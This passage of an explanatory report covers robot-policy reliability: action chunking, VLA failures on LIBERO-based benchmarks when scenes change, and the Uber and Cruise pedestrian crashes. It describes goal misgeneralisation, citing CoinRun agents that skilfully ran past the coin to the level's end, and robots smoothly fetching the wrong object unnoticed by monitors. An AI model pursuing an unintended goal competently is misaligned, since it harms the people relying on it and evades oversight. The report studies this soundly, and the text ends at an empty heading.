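Action chunking can limit the growth of errors because the policy reacts less often. As a simplified example, suppose the machine alone shrinks a deviation by 10% per step, but the policy's reaction triples the deviation each time it observes the new state. If the policy observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per step. If it does so only once every 11 steps, the deviation changes by a factor of 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94 over those 11 steps, so it slowly shrinks.

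Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, with long enough action chunks, the total error in control is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot has to execute them, not just predict them. The proof also requires the robot to be stable without the policy. Robot arms often meet this condition when the policy outputs target positions, because a PD controller pulls the arm towards each target.

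Their simulated tests fit the theory. When a robot arm had to hang up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without executing them made little lasting difference. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable on its own.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that chunking works in practice mainly because it makes up for policies' lack of memory. People rely on memory when they demonstrate a task, but many policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. If a demonstrator pauses before grasping, for example, a policy that receives only the current frame can't tell how long it has been waiting and may never move. A chunk can include both the rest of the pause and the movement that follows.

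To test this, Zeng and colleagues used programs as demonstrators, some that used memory and some that responded only to the current state. In four simulated tasks, policies that learned from the memoryless programs performed best when they took a new observation after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the demonstrator affected the best chunk length much more than measures against compounding error did, including a variant of DAgger. Policies that received a long enough history gained nothing from executing long chunks, and those that took new observations most often performed best.

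Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped even with a memoryless demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this was because the training set was small, or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and its failures were left out of the data. The two groups disagree about how much of chunking's practical benefit comes from stability, not about whether the theorem is correct. This matters for safety because a longer memory could provide much of the same benefit without slowing the robot's reactions.

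Replanning more often does not reliably correct a robot's errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to a policy's actions and measured whether they grew. The errors did not consistently shrink, whether the robot continued its current chunk of planned actions or the policy replanned from the new state. When an error grew during a chunk, replanning rarely made it clearly shrink. The result comes from one independent researcher and needs repeating, but it suggests that policies have to learn recovery explicitly.

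Chunking slows the robot's reaction most when something changes just after the policy has received an observation. According to Zeng and colleagues, leading policies may act for half a second to a second before receiving another. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers 25 to 50 cm in that time. If a wet mug begins to slip, the robot keeps its planned grip until the next chunk arrives.

*Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) proposes having the policy plan in chunks while a faster control loop corrects the actions in between. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) reports that reacting within a chunk helps more when the robot's actions have more random error. But Zeng and colleagues note that the correcting part typically receives fewer observations than the main policy and can only refine the existing plan. For example, it might tighten a grip, but it could not plan a new path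 around a person's hand.

### Teaching the robot to recover

Developers can also deliberately add deviations to the training data. While the expert controls the robot, software adds random disturbances to the actions and records what the expert intended to do. The recordings show how the expert responds when the robot is knocked off course. In the example with two machines, a disturbance in the first component would show whether the right correction is −1.5 or 0.875.

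Zhang and colleagues prove that training on a mixture of disturbed and ordinary demonstrations prevents errors from growing exponentially. The control error is then at most proportional to the task's length times the error on the demonstrations. This holds even for a machine that is unstable on its own, as long as the expert can stabilise it and both the machine and the policies behave smoothly. In simulations of running robots, the method performed about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data before training any policy. The training data had to record the intended actions, and the policy failed badly when the researchers trained it on the disturbed ones instead.

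Zhang and colleagues tested this only in simulation, and they caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots. Their smoothness assumption also may not hold during contact, because forces change abruptly when a finger touches an object. On real hardware, the disturbances can be dangerous, for example if the robot is holding a knife. An expert would have to demonstrate recovery away from people or with a harmless object in place of the knife.

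An operator can correct the policy on the real robot, as in TRANSIC, without adding random disturbances. As with DAgger, the examples come from situations that the policy reaches. But the operator steps in before the worst situations occur, so the data contains few recoveries from them.

In reinforcement learning on the robot, the policy practises in the situations that its own actions create, and its score falls when an early error causes trouble later. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open what the benefits and limits of this practice are when actions are continuous. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 improved on real robots, which is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, because the model also learned from demonstrations and corrections. Practice can also miss rare failures, since a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 1,000 practice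 runs.

### Reliability over long tasks

Errors also add up across the stages of a long task, such as opening a drawer, picking up a cup and putting it away. If each of $n$ stages succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $r^n$. A robot that is 99% reliable at each stage would complete a 100-stage task only about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of these 100-stage tasks, it could fail at only about one stage in 950.

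The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a robot breaks a safety constraint in one of every 1,000 stages, almost 10% of its 100-stage tasks include a violation.

The stages of a real task, however, are rarely independent. Developers may test each stage from a tidy starting position, but in a full task the robot starts each stage wherever the previous one left it. Kim and colleagues also warn that early mistakes can stay hidden for a while. A robot that picks up the wrong container may carry it without trouble and run into difficulty only when it pours. The true success rate can therefore be lower than 37%, even if every stage succeeded 99% of the time when tested alone.

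A shared cause can have the opposite effect. Suppose a robot is 100% reliable at each stage in half of all kitchens and 98% reliable in the other half, perhaps because of poor lighting. Its average reliability per stage is still 99%, but it completes about 57% of 100-stage tasks overall. In the difficult kitchens it completes only 13%, so the overall figure would mislead anyone using the robot there.

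Retrying can help a lot. If the robot notices every failed stage and can retry it once with an independent 99% chance of success, each stage becomes 99.99% reliable and the whole task about 99%. But the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, as when Mario keeps running into the same obstacle. Some failures, such as breaking a glass, also make a second attempt impossible.

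## What robot models do when the scene changes

A scene can differ from a policy's training data as early as the first camera image, before any small error grows. Suppose a robot has learned in one kitchen to put a mug in the sink. Somebody may then bump the camera, the evening light may turn yellow, or the mug may be on the other side of the tap. The arm may start from an unusual pose because the last job ended there. The owner may say "rinse my cup" where the demonstrators always said "put the mug in the sink", or ask for a jug that never appeared in the training data.

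A person would barely notice most of these changes. When researchers tested VLAs on them in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation, many that had scored almost perfectly in familiar scenes failed badly. Some missed or dropped the object. Others smoothly carried out a familiar movement that no longer fitted the scene.

### How a policy learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right action in the training scenes for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. If a mug stands in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the mug" and "reach for that place" produce the same movement, so imitation learning doesn't favour either rule.

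Even an ideal learner would partly rely on the usual place. Suppose the mug's position varies around that place with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the policy's visual estimate of the displacement has a random error with standard deviation $\eta$. If both follow a normal distribution, the most accurate policy moves the gripper by only a fraction $w$ of the displacement it estimates:

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \eta^2}$$

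With $\sigma$ = 1 cm and $\eta$ = 2 cm, $w$ is 0.2. This works well in training, where the mug is nearly always within 2 cm of its usual place. But if someone moves the mug by 20 cm, the gripper shifts by only 4 cm on average and misses it. Demonstrations with $\sigma$ = 20 cm would raise $w$ to 0.99 and cut the average miss from 16 cm to 2 mm. More demonstrations with the mug in its usual place would not change $w$, because $\sigma$ would stay the same.

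The same ambiguity explains Ai and colleagues' warning that a policy may ignore its instructions if each training scene came with only one task.

### Changing one thing at a time

Most of the tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm does chores such as putting a bowl on a stove. Developers usually fine-tune a model on LIBERO's demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks, with the same objects, instructions and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences as too small to see. A score of 98% therefore shows little more than that the policy can repeat what it was trained to do.

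*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes in seven ways and tested ten models. These included several versions of OpenVLA, a freely available VLA from 2024, and two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0, from the same period. The table gives the ten models' average success rate, calculated from the published scores, and the range from worst to best.

| Change | Average success | Worst to best model |
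|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 77–98% |
| Camera position or angle | 28% | 0–66% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31% | 4–50% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 51% | 12–79% |
| Extra objects, or target moved | 61% | 32–77% |
| Lighting | 61% | 4–92% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 27–84% |
| Background textures | 68% | 15–93% |

Fei and colleagues summarise the results as a fall in success rate from 95% to below 30%, but this describes only particular models under particular changes. π0, for example, fell from 94% to 16% when the camera view changed and to 7% when the starting pose changed. On the full benchmark of 10,030 tasks, the best existing model still succeeded about 70% of the time. The researchers call the changes modest, which is fair for a camera turned by 2 to 10 degrees but less so for one moved around the scene by up to 75 degrees or placed twice as far away.

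A second camera on the robot's wrist made a large difference when the external camera was moved. One version of OpenVLA succeeded 60% of the time with a wrist camera and 17% without one. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of the object stays much the same when the external camera or the lighting changes. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when the external camera's images were replaced by black frames. Success fell almost to zero when both cameras were blacked out.

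The results for two kinds of object change suggest that the policies relied on a shortcut. For half the models, adding irrelevant objects hardly lowered the success rate. Moving the target lowered it a lot, as one would expect if the policies had learned where the target usually is.

Rewording the instructions did little harm because the words had little effect on the robot's actions, so the fairly high scores were misleading. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, one of the best models did about as well as before on a group of tasks involving different objects, and much worse only on long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot usually still went for the original object.

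### The same movement after the object has gone

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its 2025 successor π0.5, running each task 50 times. All three usually succeeded in more than 90% of runs on the original tasks, and rewording the instruction or changing an object's colour or size made little difference. When the researchers changed the objects' positions, OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero and π0's almost to zero, while π0.5 averaged between 8% and 38%, depending on the group of tasks. When they changed the task itself, none of the three averaged more than about 1%.

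Such low scores suggest a systematic cause, since a merely clumsy robot would sometimes succeed by luck. According to *APT* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the position test swaps the objects' starting places. A robot that reaches for the usual place will find the wrong object there every time, so it can score zero even if it picks that object up perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues saw this in a task where they instructed the robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and left its place empty, the robot still reached there and closed its gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. These are observations of one task rather than measured rates, but they fit the low scores.

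π0.5's averages also hide how uneven its results were. It succeeded in 20% of runs in one group of ten tasks after the objects had moved. That average came almost entirely from two tasks, with success rates of 98% and 90%. In seven of the other eight tasks the rate was 2% or less.

### Several changes at once

A real room usually differs from the training scenes in several ways. Let $s_{10}$ be the success rate with only the first of two changes, $s_{01}$ with only the second, $s_{11}$ with both and $s_{00}$ with neither. If the changes acted independently, adding the second would reduce success by the same factor whether or not the first was present:

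$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{10}} = \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds 97% of the time in the original scene, 60% with a moved camera and 77% with noisy images. If the two changes affected it independently, it would succeed about 48% of the time (60 × 77/97) with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one model, with 2,000 trials per pair, and consistently found lower success rates than this calculation predicts. A developer who tests each change separately and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate how well the robot will work in a real room.

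In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 2,520 new demonstrations covering 600 tasks, then tested them while adding changes to the scenes in five steps. The rates below show both the five-model average and the score of π0.5, which did best at every level.

| Level | What it adds | Average | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object position | 39% | 65% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 30% | 53% |
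| 3 | Swapped and extra objects | 17% | 36% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 11% | 24% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8% | 18% |

Rearranging the objects caused the largest drop, which is further evidence that the policies depended on the usual layout. Wang and colleagues call the drop from rewording modest because it was only about three percentage points. But the average success rate had already fallen to 11% before the rewording, so rewording removed more than a quarter of the remaining successes.

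New kinds of objects were harder than lookalikes. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of tasks with confusingly similar objects nearby and 7% of tasks with an object of an unseen kind. Almost every model had a success rate near zero on tasks with three or more steps.

The low scores at level 1 partly reflect a strict time limit of 1.1 times the average human time. Success rates rose with more time but levelled off at about 1.3 times the human average, so slow movement explains some of the failures but far from all of them.

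*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* presents another benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, which separately tests models on familiar scenes, new combinations of familiar elements, and new surroundings. π0.5 again did best, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. In both LIBERO-Gen and LIBERO-PRO, models had more difficulty with changes to the task than with changes to the positions of objects.

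All these tests leave the target in view. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) extends LIBERO to scenes where other objects partly hide the target, as a cereal box might hide a mug, and reports that VLAs struggle there too.

### Fumbling, and doing the wrong task well

A success rate does not distinguish between dropping the right mug and delivering the wrong one. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these failures using 50 simulated tasks of the form "put this on that". They recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot finished the task. Their "intention correct rate" is the share of rollouts in which the gripper came close, so despite its name it measures only where the gripper went.

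Their best model was a version of π0 trained on a single collection of robot recordings. Its gripper came close to the correct object in 90% of rollouts, but it grasped the object in only 67% and finished the task in 49%. Most failures therefore happened after the gripper had come close to the correct object. The gripper went to the right place almost as often when the object was of a new kind. Grasping depended more on the particular object than on whether it was new. For instance, an unfamiliar drink can was generally easier to grasp than a carrot, even though carrots were common in the training data.

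Robots went to the wrong object more often when both the instruction and the scene were confusing. In one test, Fang and colleagues asked for the "rabbit's favorite vegetables" instead of a carrot. Robots rarely tried for the wrong object with that wording alone, or when a toy rabbit was added to the scene but the instruction still said "carrot". With both changes, they did so much more often, especially when run by the version of π0 that Physical Intelligence had first trained on its own robot data. An orange placed next to a carton of orange juice misled every model in that test.

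The overall success rate is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \cdot P(\text{grasp} \mid \text{reach}) \cdot P(\text{finish} \mid \text{grasp})$$

For Physical Intelligence's pretrained version of π0, the published rates give these values:

| Tasks | Reaches the right object | Then grasps it | Then finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 79% | 61% |
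| Indirect wording and misleading objects | 39% | 44% | 62% |

Once the robot held the right object, it finished the task about as often in the confusing scenes as in the original ones, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks. The main difference was where the gripper went. The measure probably understates the problem, because a gripper that only passes close to the right object on its way to another one counts as having reached it.

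The kind of failure matters for safety. Suppose someone has swapped a bottle of water with a bottle of bleach, and a person asks the robot for water. A robot that fumbles may knock the bottle over, but one that has learned to fetch whatever stands in the usual place will smoothly hand over the bleach. The movement gives the person no warning, and a runtime monitor that looks for hesitation or unusual motion may not raise an alarm. If the robot tries again, it will probably do the same thing. Better motor skills would reduce fumbling, but they would also make the robot more likely to succeed in delivering the bleach.

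Fumbling can still be worse in some cases. For example, dropping a pan of hot oil is more dangerous than fetching the wrong sauce. Doing the wrong task competently is a general concern because people and monitors are less likely to notice it in time, and because it doesn't become rarer as robots become more dexterous.

A related problem, which AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and others trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. In new levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agents had been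 correctly rewarded for getting the coin, but during training, going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

Reaching for the mug's usual place instead of the mug reflects the same kind of ambiguity. It is less clear whether the robots in these benchmarks have learned a wrong goal or just a fixed movement. CoinRun's agents adapted their route to each new level, which a memorised sequence of button presses could not do. A robot that closes its gripper on empty air shows no such adaptation, so it seems closer to replaying a fixed movement. A robot that reaches for an orange instead of the orange juice is closer to goal misgeneralisation, particularly if it adjusts its grip to the orange.

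An experimenter could test whether the robot is responding to the wrong object or just replaying a movement by moving the object while the robot reaches for it. If the gripper follows the object, the robot is responding to it. Zhou and colleagues changed the scenes only before each run, so their results don't show which was happening. The distinction matters because a fixed movement endangers only what is in its path, while a robot that adapts can carry out the wrong task even when things get in its way.

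### Whether broader training solves the problem

These benchmarks may test narrow fine-tuning more than they test VLAs. LIBERO's demonstrations contain few tasks per scene and very similar movements, which makes it easy for a model to learn shortcuts. Fang and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning can also damage abilities a model already had. PaliGemma, the image-and-text model inside π0, could answer simple questions about the instructions and objects in their tests before it was trained to control a robot, yet the finished policies did worse when the wording changed. A model trained on more varied data might not have this weakness.

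Training on more varied scenes helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned one of the OpenVLA models on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations of such scenes. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68% to about 80%, and its score on tests that changed the camera rose from 56% to 93%. Its success rate from an unusual starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%. The training data covered the same kinds of change as the test, so the result mainly shows that developers can train for changes they foresee.

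Better model design can also help. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that plans a coarse movement and then refines it. It reports 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on the original LIBERO demonstrations, compared with 70% for the best model that Fei and colleagues had tested without extra training. But *APT* points out that LIBERO-Plus never changes what the robot has to do. A high score shows that the robot can tolerate new cameras and lighting, but not that it would fetch tomato sauce if asked.

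The variety of the demonstrations may matter more than their number. When Wang and colleagues trained the same OpenVLA model on the LIBERO-Plus data, it succeeded in 0.9% of the easiest LIBERO-X tasks, compared with 29% after training on their own much smaller LIBERO-X dataset. They attribute the difference to new movements that people recorded for LIBERO-X, whereas LIBERO-Plus mostly shows LIBERO's old movements in altered scenes. This is plausible, but the easiest LIBERO-X tests also closely resemble the LIBERO-X training scenes, so the model trained on them had the advantage of familiar tasks.

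π0.5 is some evidence for broad training, since it came out ahead in LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Gen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its training on internet data together with robot data, and to its practice of dividing a task into smaller steps. Nobody varied these factors separately in the three benchmarks, so the explanation remains a guess.

In tests by Fang and colleagues, however, the version of π0 with Physical Intelligence's broad robot training finished 30% of tasks, while the version trained on just one collection of robot recordings finished 49%. Adding many different phrasings of the instructions to the fine-tuning data partly helped the broadly trained version. After this change, unfamiliar verbs did not reduce how often its gripper went to the right object, but they still lowered the share of tasks it finished by 11.5 percentage points.

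Users are likely to run into these problems even if the original model was trained on broad data. Fang and colleagues note that a VLA normally needs fine-tuning on demonstrations from the user's own robot and task before it is useful. A factory or laboratory that records a few dozen demonstrations on one table creates much the same conditions as LIBERO.

### Evidence from real rooms

Simulated images look different from real ones, so a VLA trained on real recordings may do better in a real kitchen than in a simulated one. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Its 2026 successor, π0.7, which is newer than any model in LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-X, also did well in six new rooms. π0.7's results are hard to explain if VLAs only replay memorised movements, because movements recorded in one kitchen would not clear the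 table in another.

The company ran those tests itself, and six rooms are few. LIBERO-PRO suggests that failures cluster, with a policy succeeding almost always in one arrangement and almost never in the next. Many attempts in the same room therefore say little about other rooms. Even if a robot worked perfectly in six randomly chosen rooms, it might still fail in up to 39% of all rooms, at 95% confidence, because

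$$(1 - 0.39)^6 \approx 0.05$$

To bring that limit below 5%, it would have to work in 59 rooms without a single failure.

Pooled success rates have the same weakness. The 96% reported for Apptronik's humanoids, for example, could hide poor results in one of the factories.

Smaller tests are even less conclusive. In *SO-101 Bench*, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in three of nine real-world attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 70%. Industrial Next's conveyor-belt robot faced only changes that its simulated demonstrations already covered, so its results are weak evidence of how it would handle unforeseen ones.

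## What accident investigations show about unfamiliar situations

Accident investigations trace failures through to injuries, which benchmarks rarely do. The most detailed investigations concern self-driving cars, whose recorders log what the software detected from moment to moment. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a driverless Cruise taxi seriously injured another pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. In both crashes, the software misjudged the scene, and then a rule that engineers had written for a sensible purpose made the outcome worse.

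### Tempe, 2018

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road with a 45 mph limit, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data. The times and speeds below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

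Uber's system first assigned each detected object to a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then gave the object a goal typical of that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following the lane. Finally, it combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. In its simplest form, prediction from earlier positions is

$$\hat x(t+\tau) = x(t) + \tau\,\frac{x(t)-x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

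where $x(t)$ is the object's present position, $x(t-\Delta)$ its position a moment earlier and $\hat x(t+\tau)$ the predicted position $\tau$ seconds ahead. Uber's method was more elaborate, but it needed earlier positions too, and the system discarded them whenever it changed an object's class. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that objects classed as "other" had no goal and counted as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the system could predict a path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

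It never classified this woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
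| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving. When it kept one classification long enough to predict her motion, it predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

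Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained afterwards, the system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In this crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

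The recorded speeds can be used to estimate the separate effects of the late prediction and the delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from a speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ takes $v^2/2a$, or about 27 metres at 7 m/s², so the car could no longer stop in time. Without the delay, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph, because the 5 m/s³ limit made the braking build up slowly. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. That difference matters a lot to a pedestrian, but recognising her path earlier would have mattered more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car had roughly 47 metres left and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding its normal limits, so the one-second delay would not have applied.

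The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. With its standard braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

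Uber had relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It names her distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes. People are bad at watching for faults in a machine that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator.

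Uber's software was unprepared for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk because its design did not account for such pedestrians. Uber had good reason to expect them, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met people crossing this way and were trained for it.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran a later version of the software on the recorded sensor data, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This shows that the new software could handle a crash its developers had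 studied closely, but it is much weaker evidence that the software could handle the next unusual one. Uber itself initially limited its renewed road tests to 25 mph.

### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. After the San Francisco crash, it commissioned separate reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The figures here come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the timelines from both reports.

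On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

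The taxi's software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi then detected her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 6.6 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided the impact, but the taxi issued its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her.

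The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

It did so because the software had identified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The woman was too close to the car for its lidar sensors to detect most of her body. According to a passage quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was A Big Enough Deal To Fix The Cars*, they detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports a further error about the car's location. A left-side camera had her feet and lower legs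 in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

The car could have kept dragging the woman for up to 30 metres. It stopped sooner because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a check for faulty movement. The check brought the car gradually to a halt, although it had not recognised that anyone was there.

Remote staff in Arizona could assist the car, but nobody supervised it continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes from the commissioned reports that the staff seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. Fortune (2024), however, reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Cruise's incident team initially rated the crash as minor, and a clear message that the car had moved with the woman underneath did not reach the company's crisis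 channel until 3:45 the next morning.

Cruise employees defended the car by arguing that nobody could have foreseen another vehicle throwing a person into its path. One called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". This is a partial defence of the first impact, although Koopman replies that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. It is a weak one for the dragging, because a car can stay stopped after hitting something unidentified, however that thing got there. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

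### Learned components and written rules

According to Exponent's report, machine learning produced the prediction that the woman would clear the taxi's lane. The published accounts do not establish whether the collision detector was also learned. In the Uber case, the unstable classification probably came from a learned component, since the NTSB says the system's development relied on machine learning, but the investigators did not examine how it had been trained.

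Design decisions made these errors more harmful. Uber's engineers chose to discard an object's history when its class changed, to assign jaywalkers no goal when predicting their paths, to delay emergency braking, and to brake hard only when that would prevent a crash. Cruise's engineers chose to let a car move after a collision without waiting for a person to check. Either better perception or rules that allowed for poor perception might have prevented both accidents. In Tempe, for example, the car had reason to brake for anything moving steadily into its lane, whether it was a pedestrian or a bicycle.

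Developers can at least inspect and correct a written rule, but many newer robots lack the separate stages that made the analysis possible. A VLA, for example, may not produce an intermediate record such as "bicycle, stationary". After an accident, investigators might know what the cameras recorded and how the arm moved, but not why it moved that way.

### What a recall repairs

Regulators usually deal with such faults through recalls, which for a driverless car can mean a software update. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as a car trying to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. As described, the recall covered only what a car did after a collision, and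 would not have stopped one from accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk.

An earlier Cruise recall also addressed a specific fault. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* describes how one of its cars ran into the back of a bus at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out and stopped, which the company calls reasonable and predictable behaviour. The car braked too late because of an error in predicting the movement of articulated vehicles, which have two connected sections. Later recalls of driverless cars have involved other specific hazards, such as school buses and flooded roads. Each fix can make a known situation safer, but a series of fixes does not show how many hazardous situations are still undiscovered.

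NHTSA's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026) sorts 127 frontal crashes that happened with automated driving engaged. The contributing factors include fallen debris, speed bumps, chains and ropes across the road, automatic gate arms, animals, pedestrians and parked vehicles. In one case, a car struck a piece of debris, which became stuck in a wheel well. As in San Francisco, the car kept moving with something trapped against it, and the debris caught fire. The NHTSA file does not record what the car's software had detected.

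### Humanoid robots

The public record on humanoids is much thinner. In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a child, reportedly while a person was operating it remotely. If so, the incident is weak evidence that a learned policy failed in an unfamiliar situation, because the kick may have been the operator's mistake. A learned policy may still have been involved, since an operator may command only a direction or a gesture and leave the leg movements and balance to the policy. But without the robot's logs, there is no good reason to blame the policy. Whether a person or a policy caused the kick, the incident shows that a robot can hurt someone within its reach.

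In another reported incident, a humanoid fell and its flailing limbs struck a bystander. This incident is more relevant to autonomous control, since a person can hardly steer every joint during a fall. One plausible explanation is that the robot tipped into a position that was rare or absent in its balance policy's training. The policy would keep issuing target positions, and the PD controllers would drive the joints hard towards them. Without its feet on the ground, the robot could strike someone with movements that would normally restore its balance.

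However, a hand-written recovery routine or a faulty sensor could produce the same flailing. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the policy's commands, the joint positions and the motor torques from before and during the fall, because a video shows only the resulting movement. Going limp might not have been safer, since a heavy machine that loses power can also injure whoever is beside it.

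### What incident counts leave out

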